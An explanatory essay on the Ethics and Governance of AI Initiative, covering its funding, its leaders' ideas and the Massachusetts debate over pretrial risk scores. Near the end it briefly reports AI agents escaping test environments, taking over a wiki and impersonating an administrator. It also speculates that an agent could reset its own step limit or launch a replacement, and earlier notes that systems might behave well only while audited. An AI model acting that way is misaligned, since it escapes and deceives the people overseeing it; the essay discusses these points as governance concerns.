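# The leaders of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative: Joi Ito, Jonathan Zittrain, Urs Gasser and Tim Hwang

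## Who ran the Initiative and how they chose what to fund

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a philanthropic fund and research programme on the social effects of artificial intelligence. It ran from 2017 to 2022 as a joint project of the MIT Media Lab, where engineers and designers build experimental technology, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where lawyers and social scientists study the digital world. It awarded about $23 million to 39 organisations working on subjects including disinformation, face surveillance, self-driving cars and the risk scores that criminal courts use.

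Four people led the Initiative. Joi Ito directed the Media Lab until he resigned in 2019. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, co-founded the Berkman Klein Center and chaired its faculty. Urs Gasser was the center's executive director. Tim Hwang, who came from Google, became the Initiative's director.

The leaders started when the field hardly existed. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the Initiative in 2022 for the consultancy Caribou Digital, recall three developments from 2016: large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI to recommend good practice, the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American law enforcement was using, and the Brexit vote and the US presidential election made misinformation on social media a public worry. One of the donors, Martin Tisné of the philanthropic organisation Luminate, remembered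 "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all". That sense of hurry partly explains how the leaders gave the money away.

### The donors and the missing million

The fund began on 10 January 2017 with pledges of $27 million. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, committed $10 million, and so did Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's investment firm. Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, committed $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group, committed $1 million each.

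Etulain and colleagues give a smaller total of $26 million: $10 million from Hoffman, $10 million from Luminate (which Omidyar's group of organisations had founded), $5 million from Knight and $1 million from Hewlett. They do not list Pallotta, whose $1 million pledge equals the difference. He was still on the list of donors when the fund announced its first grants in July 2017, but the director's August 2018 announcement of a new competition, *AI Initiative Announcing $750,000 Challenge on News and Information Quality*, did not include him among the supporters. The simplest reading is that his $1 million never reached the fund, though neither the Initiative nor its evaluators explain the change.

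The Miami Foundation, a community charity with experience managing money for others, held the fund and handled its daily administration, but it did not decide which grants to make.

### Offices and votes

At the launch, the people in charge were called "principals". Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists eight of them. Three came from the donors: Hoffman, Omidyar and Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen. Four came from the two host centres: the Media Lab's Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi, who directed its Ethics Initiative, and Berkman Klein's Gasser and Zittrain. The eighth was Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland.

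The host centres therefore helped run the fund from the start. In the launch announcement, Omidyar Network described a governing board on which the three largest donors and the two centres would distribute awards. MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* likewise describes a small board of leaders from each foundation and institution, advised by a group of outside experts. Ito thus helped steer the fund while directing one of the two centres it chiefly existed to support. Zittrain, as chair of Berkman Klein's faculty, and Gasser, as its chief executive, held the same double position. The founders were open about this arrangement, publicly calling the two centres "anchor institutions" and presenting them as the base for the whole effort.

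Statements by Zittrain, Ito and Gasser at the time give some idea of what each wanted from the arrangement. Zittrain said that very different uses of AI had in common "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people", which he thought sometimes liberating and sometimes deeply worrying. Ito was more interested in how the Initiative was organized. "Instead of setting up an institution, we've decided to create a dynamic network," he told MIT News. Gasser welcomed the first grants as a way of bringing in voices from other parts of the world.

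The fund made those first grants in July 2017. It committed $7.6 million, of which $5.9 million went to the two hosts, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. The remaining $1.7 million went to seven groups in New York, Rio de Janeiro, Hong Kong, Brussels and elsewhere. Among them, AI Now was to study bias, data collection and healthcare, and Access Now was to write practical guidelines for the European Union's new data protection law.

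The Initiative adopted a more regular structure only in October 2017, when it set up a steering committee of 18 members, six of them with a vote, to advise on procedure and the choice of grantees. Etulain and colleagues give these numbers but don't name the six voting members, so it is unclear whether the leaders of the host centres voted on grants to their own institutions. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative* describes the centre as having a "key strategic and advisory role" in the Initiative, alongside the research that the Initiative funded there.

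The committee hired Hwang. According to his Just Security contributor profile, *Tim Hwang*, he had been Google's global public policy lead on AI, dealing with governments and civil society about the technology's social effects. His job was to coordinate the selection of projects with the two centres and to oversee every grant. He also spoke publicly for the Initiative and signed many of its announcements. Before the committee existed, and so before Hwang was hired, the fund had already committed a sum equal to almost a third of everything it would ever award.

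### Three ways of giving money

The Initiative made awards in three ways. The amounts below come from Etulain and colleagues, and the shares and averages are calculated from them.

| Route | Awards | Total | Share of all awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% | $2.9 million |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% | $279,000 |
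| AI and the News Challenge (open call) | 7 | $750,000 | 3% | $107,000 |

Berkman Klein received $8,314,773 over three years and the Media Lab $6,167,663 over two, so the Media Lab received somewhat more per year. The money paid for existing and new projects at the two centres. The centres presumably made many of the funding choices themselves, since the recipient of a grant for a whole programme of work usually decides much of the detail.

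Network grants went to outside organisations that the director or the two centres already knew. There was no call for proposals, and Knight Foundation had told would-be applicants at the launch that the fund was not planning one, though it welcomed conversations. The evaluators describe this approach as a "Silicon Valley mindset", which meant deciding fast, responding to opportunities as they arose, and avoiding an overly formal selection process. Some interviewees compared the resulting mix of grants to a series of bets, made to find out which approaches would have an effect.

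The largest grant of Hwang's time was $750,000 in seed money for The Markup, a new investigative newsroom that reports on how powerful institutions use technology. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative also gave $400,000 to research teams under Moritz Hardt at Berkeley and Zachary Lipton at Carnegie Mellon to give fairness and explainability in machine learning (algorithms that improve as they collect data) a firmer scientific basis. Another $135,000 went to Finale Doshi-Velez's laboratory at Harvard's engineering school. The reasoning was that a useful explanation of a machine's decision depends on who is asking and why, so researchers have to work out interpretability separately for each setting. Her group studied the courtroom, looking at how judges' decisions change when they can see the main features behind a pretrial risk assessment, a statistical score that helps decide whether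 an accused person goes to jail before trial.

Another network grant gave $300,000 to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, whose statisticians have supplied evidence to truth commissions and war crimes tribunals, to evaluate how well these automated risk scores work. Hwang wrote that part of the money would support joint work with Media Lab researchers on "intervention over prediction", an approach that Ito was helping to develop.

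The Initiative promised $500,000 over two years to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *AI Initiative to Partner with the ACLU of Massachusetts on Accountable AI*. The two had already worked together for a year, and had jointly urged caution over a proposal to make pretrial risk assessment compulsory across the state. According to Etulain and colleagues, the new money paid for research and public campaigning on the government's use of face surveillance.

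The ACLU case shows the appeal of giving money this way. After a year of working with the ACLU, the Initiative knew more about what it was funding than it could have learned from an application form. The drawback is that an organisation nobody at MIT or Harvard had met was unlikely to get funding.

In August 2018 Hwang announced that the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative would also seek projects through an open call on AI and the news. Its stated aim was to widen the range of "ideas, tools and communities" at work on the problem, at a time when a handful of private companies were driving most of the technology. The competition asked for ways to make platforms more transparent, detect machine-made propaganda, help journalists understand AI, and redesign news services. The Initiative expected to give each winner between $75,000 and $200,000 for a year's work, and favoured new pilots that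 would not happen without its funding over programmes already running.

The Initiative received more than 500 applications, half of them from outside the United States. Nearly fifty reviewers from newsrooms, universities and technology companies helped to assess them, and the Initiative chose 66 finalists and then seven winners, whom it announced in March 2019. Hwang described their plans in the Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*. Tattle, a small Indian project, would help fact-checkers deal with rumours on WhatsApp. The Argentine fact-checkers of Chequeado would investigate automated decisions in Latin America. The Rochester Institute of Technology would look for ways to expose fake video and audio, and the Seattle Times would report for a year on automation and work.

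Hwang told the evaluators that the winning projects were mostly small and experimental, that they did not always come from an established organisation, and that the design was meant to allow quick awards for "prototype-style projects". This description fits Tattle, whose founders left their full-time jobs on the strength of the grant, better than it fits the Seattle Times and two American universities. The open call was not especially quick either, since the winners were announced six months after it opened. Defenders of the Silicon Valley mindset can point out that the competition took all this time and reviewing to award $750,000, the same sum that The Markup received in one grant, and that some 500 applicants received nothing.

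Yet the open call reached people whom the other routes had missed. The evaluators counted only six grantees out of 39 based outside the United States, and two of them, Chequeado and Tattle, came in through the competition, which distributed 3% of the money. Universities received 80% of all funding, and Etulain and colleagues conclude that, given its international ambitions, the Initiative could have done more to diversify its grantees by location and type of institution. They advise future funders to survey a field before choosing grantees, and perhaps to cap the number of grants that any one type of organisation or country can receive. This advice seems reasonable for a fund with several years to spend its money, but a survey in the spring of 2017 might have found little, because the field had yet to take shape.

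### Assembly and the joint course

The hosts spent some of their money on teaching, which shows the leaders' own preferences most clearly. Assembly, a program that Berkman Klein and the Media Lab ran together, was older than the fund. It brought experienced developers and other technology professionals to Harvard for an intensive three-week course, after which they spent twelve weeks in teams building something that addressed a hard public problem. The first theme was cybersecurity, and from 2018, with the Initiative's support, it was AI.

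Engineers who had spent months beside lawyers, regulators and social scientists were meant to carry the experience back into industry. One member of the 2019 group became a full-time ethicist at their own company. Others turned their team's prototype into the Data Nutrition Project, an organisation that designs a standard label for datasets, like the one on packaged food, so that developers can see what a dataset contains before training a system on it. The Initiative later gave the project $230,000, and another $60,000 to an "accelerator" for Assembly teams that wanted to continue.

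Ito and Zittrain also taught together in 2018. Etulain and colleagues list the two centres' joint course, Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in AI, under 2018/2019, along with two Berkman Klein seminars on compliance and on AI and the law. By 2022 none of the three still seemed to be offered, although many other universities were teaching the subject.

### Overlapping roles

The field was small, and the same people and institutions had several roles in it. Ito was a principal of the fund, the head of a host centre, and a trustee of Knight Foundation, one of the fund's donors. Hwang had earlier led a project on intelligent systems at the research institute Data & Society, according to the Skoll Foundation's biography of him. Data & Society received $200,000 from the Initiative, but its first award dates from July 2017, before the steering committee hired Hwang.

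Five of the 29 network grants, totalling roughly $1.3 million, went to Harvard programmes other than Berkman Klein. They included $700,000 to the Shorenstein Center for work on media manipulation and about $281,000 to a law school programme on armed conflict. Including the anchor grants, MIT and Harvard received just over two thirds of everything the Initiative awarded. One of the reviewers in the open call worked at the Seattle Times, which was also a winner. The announcement does not list which reviewers read which applications.

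Hwang was also among the grantees. The evaluators list awards to him and to the University of Texas at Austin for COGSEC, a virtual conference in 2021 that taught practical skills for investigating media manipulation and drew 874 people. He filed a final report on it that October, by which time the evaluators refer to him as the Initiative's previous director. How much he received is uncertain. The evaluators' annex lists "$400,000 each" for Hwang and the university, or $800,000 in total, but the other 27 network grants in the annex add up to about $7.63 million, which leaves only about $460,000 of the network total for both awards. Some of that may have gone to the University of Utah, since the evaluators credit it with a product of the Initiative but list no grant to it.

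## Joi Ito's case for public control of AI, and the argument against risk scores in court

Ito made his case for public control of AI on his blog in June 2016, half a year before the fund began, with judges as his main example (Ito 2016). He described a meeting at which he and others discussed letting machines set bail and grant parole. He thought it reasonable to assume that machines would make these decisions much more accurately than people. A philosopher and several members of the clergy objected that society needed human judges, and that this mattered even more than getting the "correct" answer.

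Ito saw two ways to meet the objection. One was to keep a human in the loop, with the machine advising a judge who made the decision. He had doubts about this, because experience in medicine and aviation suggested that people sometimes overrule a machine when it is right, and because a judge might come to trust the machine so much that it effectively ran the court. The other was to put society in the loop. The public would train the machine, and could test and audit it, until people felt that it fairly represented their differing values.

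The phrase came from Iyad Rahwan, a professor at the Media Lab, whom Ito also credited with many of the ideas. Ito extended them to the courtroom and to the question of blame. He suggested that if the public had enough control over how a self-driving car behaves, it might also accept responsibility for the damage the car does, which would ease the manufacturer's product liability problem.

Rahwan (2017) used money from the fund to develop the phrase into a framework in *Society-in-the-Loop*. In his account, a human operator catches the machine's errors and can be held accountable for them. That is enough when everyone shares the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot and everyone on board wants to land safely. But an algorithm that steers millions of cars will sometimes have to trade the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians, and no operator has the standing to make that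 choice for both. Society has to decide which values take priority and who is made worse off. Rahwan therefore defines society in the loop as human in the loop plus a social contract, meaning the agreement by which citizens accept a government's power in return for some control over it.

Someone then has to check that the machine complies with the agreement. Rahwan thinks reading its code would reveal little, since discrimination often arises only when an algorithm is applied to real data. He prefers auditors who test behaviour, for instance by submitting fake job applications to a hiring system. He also notes that a system might detect the test and comply only while it lasts, as some cars did in emissions tests, so auditing has to continue after the system goes into use.

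### The Moral Machine

Rahwan's group had already built a tool for finding out what the public wants. On the Moral Machine website, visitors decide whether a self-driving car about to crash should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups vary from one dilemma to the next in size, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are inside the car or crossing the road, and whether they are people or pets. This variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

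The site had collected 28 million decisions by April 2017, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI & Society* (2017), and close to 40 million by the time the team published its results in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia. Visitors also tended to spare people of higher social status.

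That last result shows the trouble with counting preferences. A car that spared executives ahead of homeless people would be hard to defend, however many visitors had voted for it. The visitors had also chosen to play, so they were not a cross-section of any public. The researchers replied in *Nature* that they were not asking governments to follow the totals. They added that a government that decides to give children no special protection should expect to have to explain that decision to a public that feels otherwise.

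Etulain and colleagues report that a member of the German commission on self-driving cars said the research was important in drafting the commission's ethical guidelines. But the guidelines forbid cars to choose between people by age, which was one of the strongest preferences in the data.

Rahwan had anticipated part of the objection. He cites the journalist Walter Lippmann, who held that public opinion cannot settle questions that need expertise, because nobody can be well informed about everything. Rahwan sees much merit in this but answers that experts cannot dictate a society's values either. He also mentions a method without vote counting, in which the car does what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Somebody would still have to pick that method over a vote, and his framework does not settle who. Ito and Rahwan explain why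 the public should have a say, but not how to turn many conflicting answers into one rule that the losers would accept. This seems to be the main gap in society in the loop as they left it.

### Extended intelligence, and AI as a mirror

In late 2017, Ito's essay *Resisting Reduction* attacked the singularity, the belief that exponentially improving machines will soon carry humanity beyond its present condition. He proposed the natural ecosystem as a better model for AI. An ecosystem doesn't maximise a single quantity. Many "currencies" circulate in it, and feedback between them lets it flourish while keeping each part in check. The essay grew out of discussions of a book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, Ito called the essay the first phase of an open publishing project with the MIT Press, in which readers' comments would shape the next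 version.

Ito called his alternative "extended intelligence", which treats AI as part of a network of people and machines rather than as a rival mind. Writing for the ACLU in April 2018, he linked extended intelligence to his earlier proposal, describing it as the principle of "bringing society or humans into the loop". A year later, he called the singularity a religion in his *Wired* article *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*. The Berkman Klein Center highlighted a passage in which he wrote that "instead of trying to control or design or even understand systems", people should design systems that act as responsible parts of larger ones.

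This fits poorly with what he wrote in 2016, when he wanted the public to be the machine's "ultimate creator and controller". Auditing a system requires understanding it at least a little, and holding somebody responsible requires identifying who controlled it, but nobody controls an ecosystem. Extended intelligence works as a warning against optimising one number, but it gives legislators much less guidance than society in the loop does.

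The Berkman Klein Center lists among Ito's essays *AI isn't a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror*. The title fits an example he had used in 2016. Where police stop and frisk people in certain neighbourhoods, the data will show more crime there. Anyone who uses a model trained on such data as a crystal ball will conclude that the residents are dangerous, when the same model, used as a mirror, can show where the police have been looking.

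### Prediction and intervention

By the time of his ACLU essay, Ito had changed his mind about machines in court. He wrote of a "growing body of research" showing flaws in automated judgments about accused people. In the meantime he had worked on the subject with Zittrain and three Media Lab researchers, Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Madars Virza. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) wanted to move the debate from whether risk scores are biased to what they are for.

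The debate about bias had reached an impasse. Some critics wanted a score to make its mistakes equally often for black and white defendants. Defenders wanted a given score to mean the same probability for everyone. Mathematicians had shown that when two groups have different rates of re-arrest, no imperfect score can do both. Barabas and colleagues thought that this dispute took for granted that the purpose of a score is to predict. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

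1. A risk score comes from past records, so it shows who tends to fail under the conditions that produced those records.
2. A court's decision changes the conditions. Jail, supervision and help all affect what a person does next.
3. A court therefore needs to know which measure would lower the risk.
4. Something that predicts failure need not cause it, so the score cannot supply this knowledge.
5. Experiments can, and so, less securely, can careful comparisons of similar people who received different treatment.

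They conclude that courts should use data to diagnose the causes of crime and test remedies. Machine learning would still be useful for finding patterns that researchers then test.

There is fairly good evidence that courts change what they are trying to predict. Barabas and colleagues cite research in which high bail, which often leads to jail before trial, increased reoffending in the long run. Jail can weaken families and cause people to lose their jobs. If a score sends someone to jail and the person later reoffends, the record will seem to confirm the score.

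They illustrate the difference between predicting and causing with an example from the researchers Prins and Reich. Intensive policing in a district leads to more arrests and also makes residents resent the police. Resentment will then predict re-arrest quite well, and a court might order therapy to reduce the resentment, but arrests will continue because the policing has not changed. Risk scores can also leave out causes that nearly all defendants share. If almost every defendant is poor, poverty cannot help a model tell them apart, so it drops out of the score however much crime it causes.

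A hypothetical example shows what an experiment adds. Suppose 1,000 defendants receive the same high risk score, which correctly predicts that 30% of them will miss a court date if released. Jailing all 1,000 would prevent 300 people from missing court, but it would also lock up 700 who would have appeared.

Now suppose the court releases everyone and sends text reminders to 500 of them, chosen at random. In the group without reminders, 150 people (30%) miss their court date, compared with 100 (20%) in the group with reminders. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should otherwise be much alike, so the court can attribute the difference of ten percentage points to the reminders. Sending reminders to all 1,000 people would reduce missed dates from 300 to about 200 without jailing anyone.

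The court could also check which defendants benefited. Suppose half of them had recently moved house and were not getting their post. Reminders cut the rate from 30% to 10% in that group, while it stayed at 30% among the rest. Both groups had the same score, so the court could not have used it to identify whom a reminder would help. The score would also be out of date once the reminders began, since it would still put the movers' risk at 30%.

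Barabas and colleagues cite a real trial of this kind in Philadelphia, in which light supervision in the community reduced new crimes by low-risk offenders more than intensive supervision by law enforcement did. But they also report a survey in which only 16% of the criminal justice measures evaluated had been tested in a randomised experiment, so a court that took their advice straight away would often have no causal evidence to use.

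Their argument is weaker when they connect prediction with the growth of American prisons. They write that the move towards standardised decisions since the 1970s "accompanied" a sharp rise in incarceration. That is a correlation, and they warn courts not to mistake correlation for cause, though they also cite scholars who have linked the two in more detail.

### The case for the scores

A judge without a risk score still has to predict whether a defendant will return to court, using a criminal record, a short hearing and intuition. The fair comparison is therefore between the score and the judge's guess. Ito himself had pointed in 2016 to research suggesting that experts set bail and grant parole badly. One study he mentioned found that parole decisions depended on whether the board had eaten lunch, though he noted that the study had critics.

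In *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin concede that the tools may not remove racial bias but see no evidence that they make it worse. They argue that tools that could improve on judges' current decisions should not be dismissed merely because they are imperfect. Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist who develops machine learning models, and her co-authors are a psychologist and a law professor.

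This is a good answer to anyone who would simply take the scores away, but a weaker one to Barabas and colleagues, who object that a judge with an accurate forecast still doesn't know what to do. A court can also use the two kinds of evidence together. If it can afford to drive only 50 people to their hearings, a score can help it avoid spending the money on people who would have come anyway, and an experiment can then establish whether the lifts make a difference.

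### The letters to the Massachusetts legislature

On 27 October 2017 the Massachusetts Senate passed a criminal justice bill that required the state's pretrial services to create or choose a risk assessment tool. Thirteen days later eleven researchers from Harvard and MIT, including Ito, Zittrain and Gasser, wrote to the legislature in their own names. *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017) was milder than the academic paper. They accepted that the tools "may have a place" in criminal justice and might sometimes improve on existing practice, but they asked the state to study the matter, ideally before requiring a tool.

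Much of the letter is practical. It asks for regular checks of a tool's predictions against what defendants did, overseen by an independent group. It points out that the score at which a person becomes "high risk" is a policy choice, not a mathematical one. It asks for tools that measure different risks separately, because a defendant who may miss court because of mental illness is different from one who may commit a violent crime. It also warns against depending on private suppliers, citing the towns that bought unreliable voting machines after the disputed 2000 election and then could not get out of the contracts.

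Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues sent a second letter in February 2018, while a committee was reconciling the Senate's bill with the House's. Both versions contained provisions on risk assessment, according to *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators* (2018), by Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. In *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, they were blunter than before, writing that the right approach was "not a mandate in favor of adoption".

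The law that passed in April 2018 assigned a special commission to evaluate risk assessment and dropped the requirement that pretrial services create or choose a tool. Etulain and colleagues count this among the Initiative's effects on policy, saying that the legislature modified the bill in line with the two centres' recommendations. Their sources are the centres' own reports and an interview with Ito.

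The result matched the request in the letters, but the legislature was also under other pressure. In *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package*, Brownsberger (2017), a state senator, attributes the retreat to a "continuing drum beat of negative feedback" from people whom the senators had expected to support them. The senators came to fear that their scheme would lead judges to impose more conditions on people who had not been convicted. Brownsberger rewrote his account after the law passed, and it does not mention the researchers. The Massachusetts Bail Fund, a charity that posts bail for poor defendants, had also opposed the bill, partly because of the risk tool. The letters probably helped, but the only evidence that they were decisive is the centres' own testimony.

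The researchers became more critical after that. In July 2019 Zittrain and 26 others signed a statement that the tools had flaws serious enough to undermine their accuracy and validity, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019). Colin Doyle, a Harvard lawyer, presented the statement with Barabas and Dinakar and also briefed the Massachusetts commission.

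The Massachusetts special commission on bail reform published its *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* in December 2019, a few months after Ito's resignation. The report advised against risk tools "at this time", mainly because judges seemed to be managing without them. In 2016, judges had jailed only about 9% of defendants before trial, and 86% of those released had come to every court date.

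These figures are weaker support than they look because they only show how released defendants behaved. Nobody can observe whether the jailed 9% would have come to court too. The Bail Fund's experience suggests that many would have. One of its volunteers wrote in a comment under Brownsberger's article that in nearly 300 closed cases where the fund had paid bail, only 10 people had forfeited it. The commission's data show that among defendants who had bail set, the amount exceeded $5,000 for 19.1% of non-white defendants and 11.3% of white ones. The comparison does not adjust for charges, but disparities like this make people want risk scores.

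Rejecting risk scores also had a drawback, because Massachusetts kept cash bail, which Barabas and colleagues had themselves called ineffective. The commission observed that states that abolish cash bail, for all crimes or for some, tend to adopt risk scores at the same time. New Jersey had done so, and California planned to under a bill that divided the Partnership on AI.

The new law did require pretrial services to remind defendants of their court dates. Brownsberger hoped that judges would feel less need to set cash bail if the reminders worked. By the end of 2019 the courts were piloting text-message reminders, and the commission recommended evaluating the pilot and publishing the findings.

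## Duties, institutions and hardware: how Zittrain, Gasser and Hwang would govern AI

When the fund began in 2017, Zittrain worried that AI was shifting judgment away from people. Two years later he stated this worry more precisely, in a form that applies even when the machine's judgment is better than a person's.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain's July 2019 essay *Intellectual Debt* is about relying on answers without knowing why they work. Intellectual debt builds up until someone finds the explanation. His first example is modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. The manufacturer states in the leaflet that the drug's mechanism is unknown. Companies often find medicines by trying substances on mice and keeping whatever works. Zittrain dates aspirin's discovery to 1897 and the explanation of how it works to 1995.

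Machine learning extends this habit to any field with enough data. It finds patterns that predict well but reveal little about causes, a limitation that Zittrain and his co-authors had already pointed out in "Interventions over Predictions". One danger is that nobody can tell in advance where such a system will fail. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image software identified it as guacamole.

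Zittrain thinks the debt compounds when unexplained systems feed one another, and he illustrates this with two Amazon sellers of a biology book. Every day the first seller set its price at 99.83% of the second's, and the second set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Together, the two rules raised both prices by almost 27% a day. At that rate a $20 book takes about 48 days to reach $1.7 million, which was the price of the cheaper copy when the biologist Michael Eisen found it in 2011. Each rule was sensible on its own, since the first seller wanted to be the cheapest and the second probably had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in.

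The example supports only part of his case, because the price rise didn't depend on opacity. Eisen worked out both rules with simple arithmetic, and Zittrain accepts that the sellers surely used no sophisticated machine learning. The prices kept rising because nobody was watching the two rules together, so a perfect explanation of each rule on its own would not have helped. Opaque systems would presumably make such an interaction harder to diagnose.

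Zittrain largely agrees that people have always used things they didn't understand, and have mostly been better off for it. Only a "consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown, he writes, and nobody needs a theory to enjoy a pizza recipe that an AI devised. But he argues that the risk grows with the stakes and with the number of unexplained things in use. Ten drugs can be combined in 1,013 ways and twenty in more than a million. Nobody can test every combination, so doctors discover the bad ones when patients fall ill, though the problem at least stays within medicine.

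He therefore wants society to keep a balance sheet of its intellectual debt, recording where it relies on unexplained answers. Companies whose systems reach a threshold of public use would deposit their data and algorithms with academics, much as inventors disclose their methods in return for a patent. Researchers could then work first on the gaps in understanding that look most dangerous.

He does not say who would compel the companies to do this. He also mentions the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that some relationships in nature may be predictable but too complex for any theory. If Weinberger is right, part of the debt is permanent, and the balance sheet would serve more as a list of hazards than as a research plan.

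### Companies that owe their users loyalty

Zittrain's other main proposal concerns the data companies hold about people. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had developed the idea of the information fiduciary, a company that owes a duty of loyalty to the people whose data it holds. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, Balkin and Zittrain (2016) asked why Google and Facebook are allowed to use people's information for their own ends when doctors and lawyers are not.

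Their duty would bind only the companies that accepted it. According to Balkin's *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016), these companies would promise to keep data secure, disclose breaches, and not use personal data to discriminate unfairly or abuse users' trust. They could share data only with others who accepted similar rules. In return, the federal government would override many state and local privacy laws, giving the companies one set of rules. Balkin and Zittrain proposed the same exchange for firms that use algorithms in finance, marketing and hiring.

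Zittrain gave examples of disloyalty in *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (Harvard Business Review, 2018). A navigation app would breach the duty if it sent a driver past a particular Burger King to earn a commission. A platform would also breach it by pushing payday loans at people it had identified as financially and emotionally vulnerable. Advertising dog food to dog owners would remain acceptable. For doubtful cases, he suggested that companies should be able to ask a public authority for a ruling in advance, as American taxpayers can.

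In December 2018 a group of Democratic senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii brought the idea to Congress in the Data Care Act. Schatz reintroduced it in 2021, but neither version became law. The bill would have required online services to accept duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. Its duty of loyalty was narrower than Zittrain's. It would have barred a company from using data to benefit itself to the user's detriment only if the use also caused foreseeable, material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. The Burger King detour, which adds a few minutes to a drive, might well have been legal.

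David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, noted in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019) that Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken supportively of the idea. The proposal's critics were troubled partly because a company might like it. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) objected that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests conflict with those of users whenever surveillance is profitable. They also argued that the duty would leave the platforms' market power and surveillance business intact, and feared that lawmakers would become complacent and give up on stronger regulation too early.

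Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, they would have to comply, just as they do with environmental rules. He also presented the duty as an addition to competition law, which could deal with market power. His first point seems right, since publicly traded fund managers owe duties to their clients and have shareholders too.

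But it works better for the Data Care Act than for the voluntary bargain of 2016. If companies can choose, those that profit most from disloyalty have the least reason to sign up. Zittrain seemed to notice this problem in 2018. He still preferred voluntary status, but he wanted all major competitors to meet a common baseline because loyalty could cut into profits.

The objection about the business model is harder to answer, partly because Balkin agrees with much of the diagnosis. In an abstract published by Lawfare, he writes that offering free services in exchange for data encourages companies to "surveil, addict, and manipulate" their users. A court enforcing loyalty would have to decide when an engaging feed becomes a disloyal one. The comparison with doctors helps little here, since doctors don't usually earn more by keeping a patient longer.

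### Zittrain on agents and self-improving AI

In 2024 Zittrain applied the duty of loyalty to AI agents, programs that receive a general goal, work out the steps and carry them out. He explained his proposals in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). One of his worries was that someone could start an agent and forget about it. A person with a grudge might pay $500 for an agent to harass someone wherever they appeared online, and the agent could continue long after its owner lost interest.

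He made three proposals:

- **Loyalty.** An agent should put the lawful interests of the person it represents first. A free agent that earns commissions on what it recommends would have a conflict of interest.
- **An expiry limit.** Data packets on the internet carry a counter, and routers discard a packet that has made too many hops. An agent should likewise stop after a certain number of steps until a human restarts it.
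- **Labels.** An agent's messages should carry something like a licence plate, through which the authorities could trace whoever was responsible. Companies that used the labels would have a cap on their liability if something went wrong.

The expiry limit is the simplest of these, but a capable agent, unlike a packet, might reset its own counter or launch a replacement. The labels seem more practical. According to AI Frontiers, existing and proposed technical standards can support verifiable claims about an agent and the person behind it. Criminals would leave the label off, but Zittrain thinks its absence would make people suspicious, for example if an unlabelled caller ordered a thousand pizzas.

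An agent's loyalty to its user doesn't protect other people. The harassing agent, for example, is loyal to the person who paid for it. Zittrain has since addressed this problem more directly, asking in a conversation with the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry what agents owe to society as well as to the people they talk to. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Agents and Trust* (2025) introduces that conversation.

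Later events support his worry about unattended agents. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to coordinate their work. One agent made an account whose name looked the same as the administrator's, so a label would have to work even when an agent impersonates people.

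Zittrain has also become more doubtful about leaving AI to private companies. In *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* (Harvard Magazine, April 2026), he said the government had become "just another customer" for AI, which made it hard to see how the public interest was represented. He expected AI companies to argue, as social media companies had, that they could not afford to be liable for everything their products produce. He found it hard to accept that a model's output is somebody else's content, since it comes from the company.

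In October 2026 the *Harvard Gazette* interviewed Zittrain about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. In the resulting article, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (Mulcahy, 2026), Zittrain called anyone with a firm timetable "deluded or selling something". He also pointed out that people might ask each generation to refine the definition of "better", and that after a few generations the result could be very different from what they started with.

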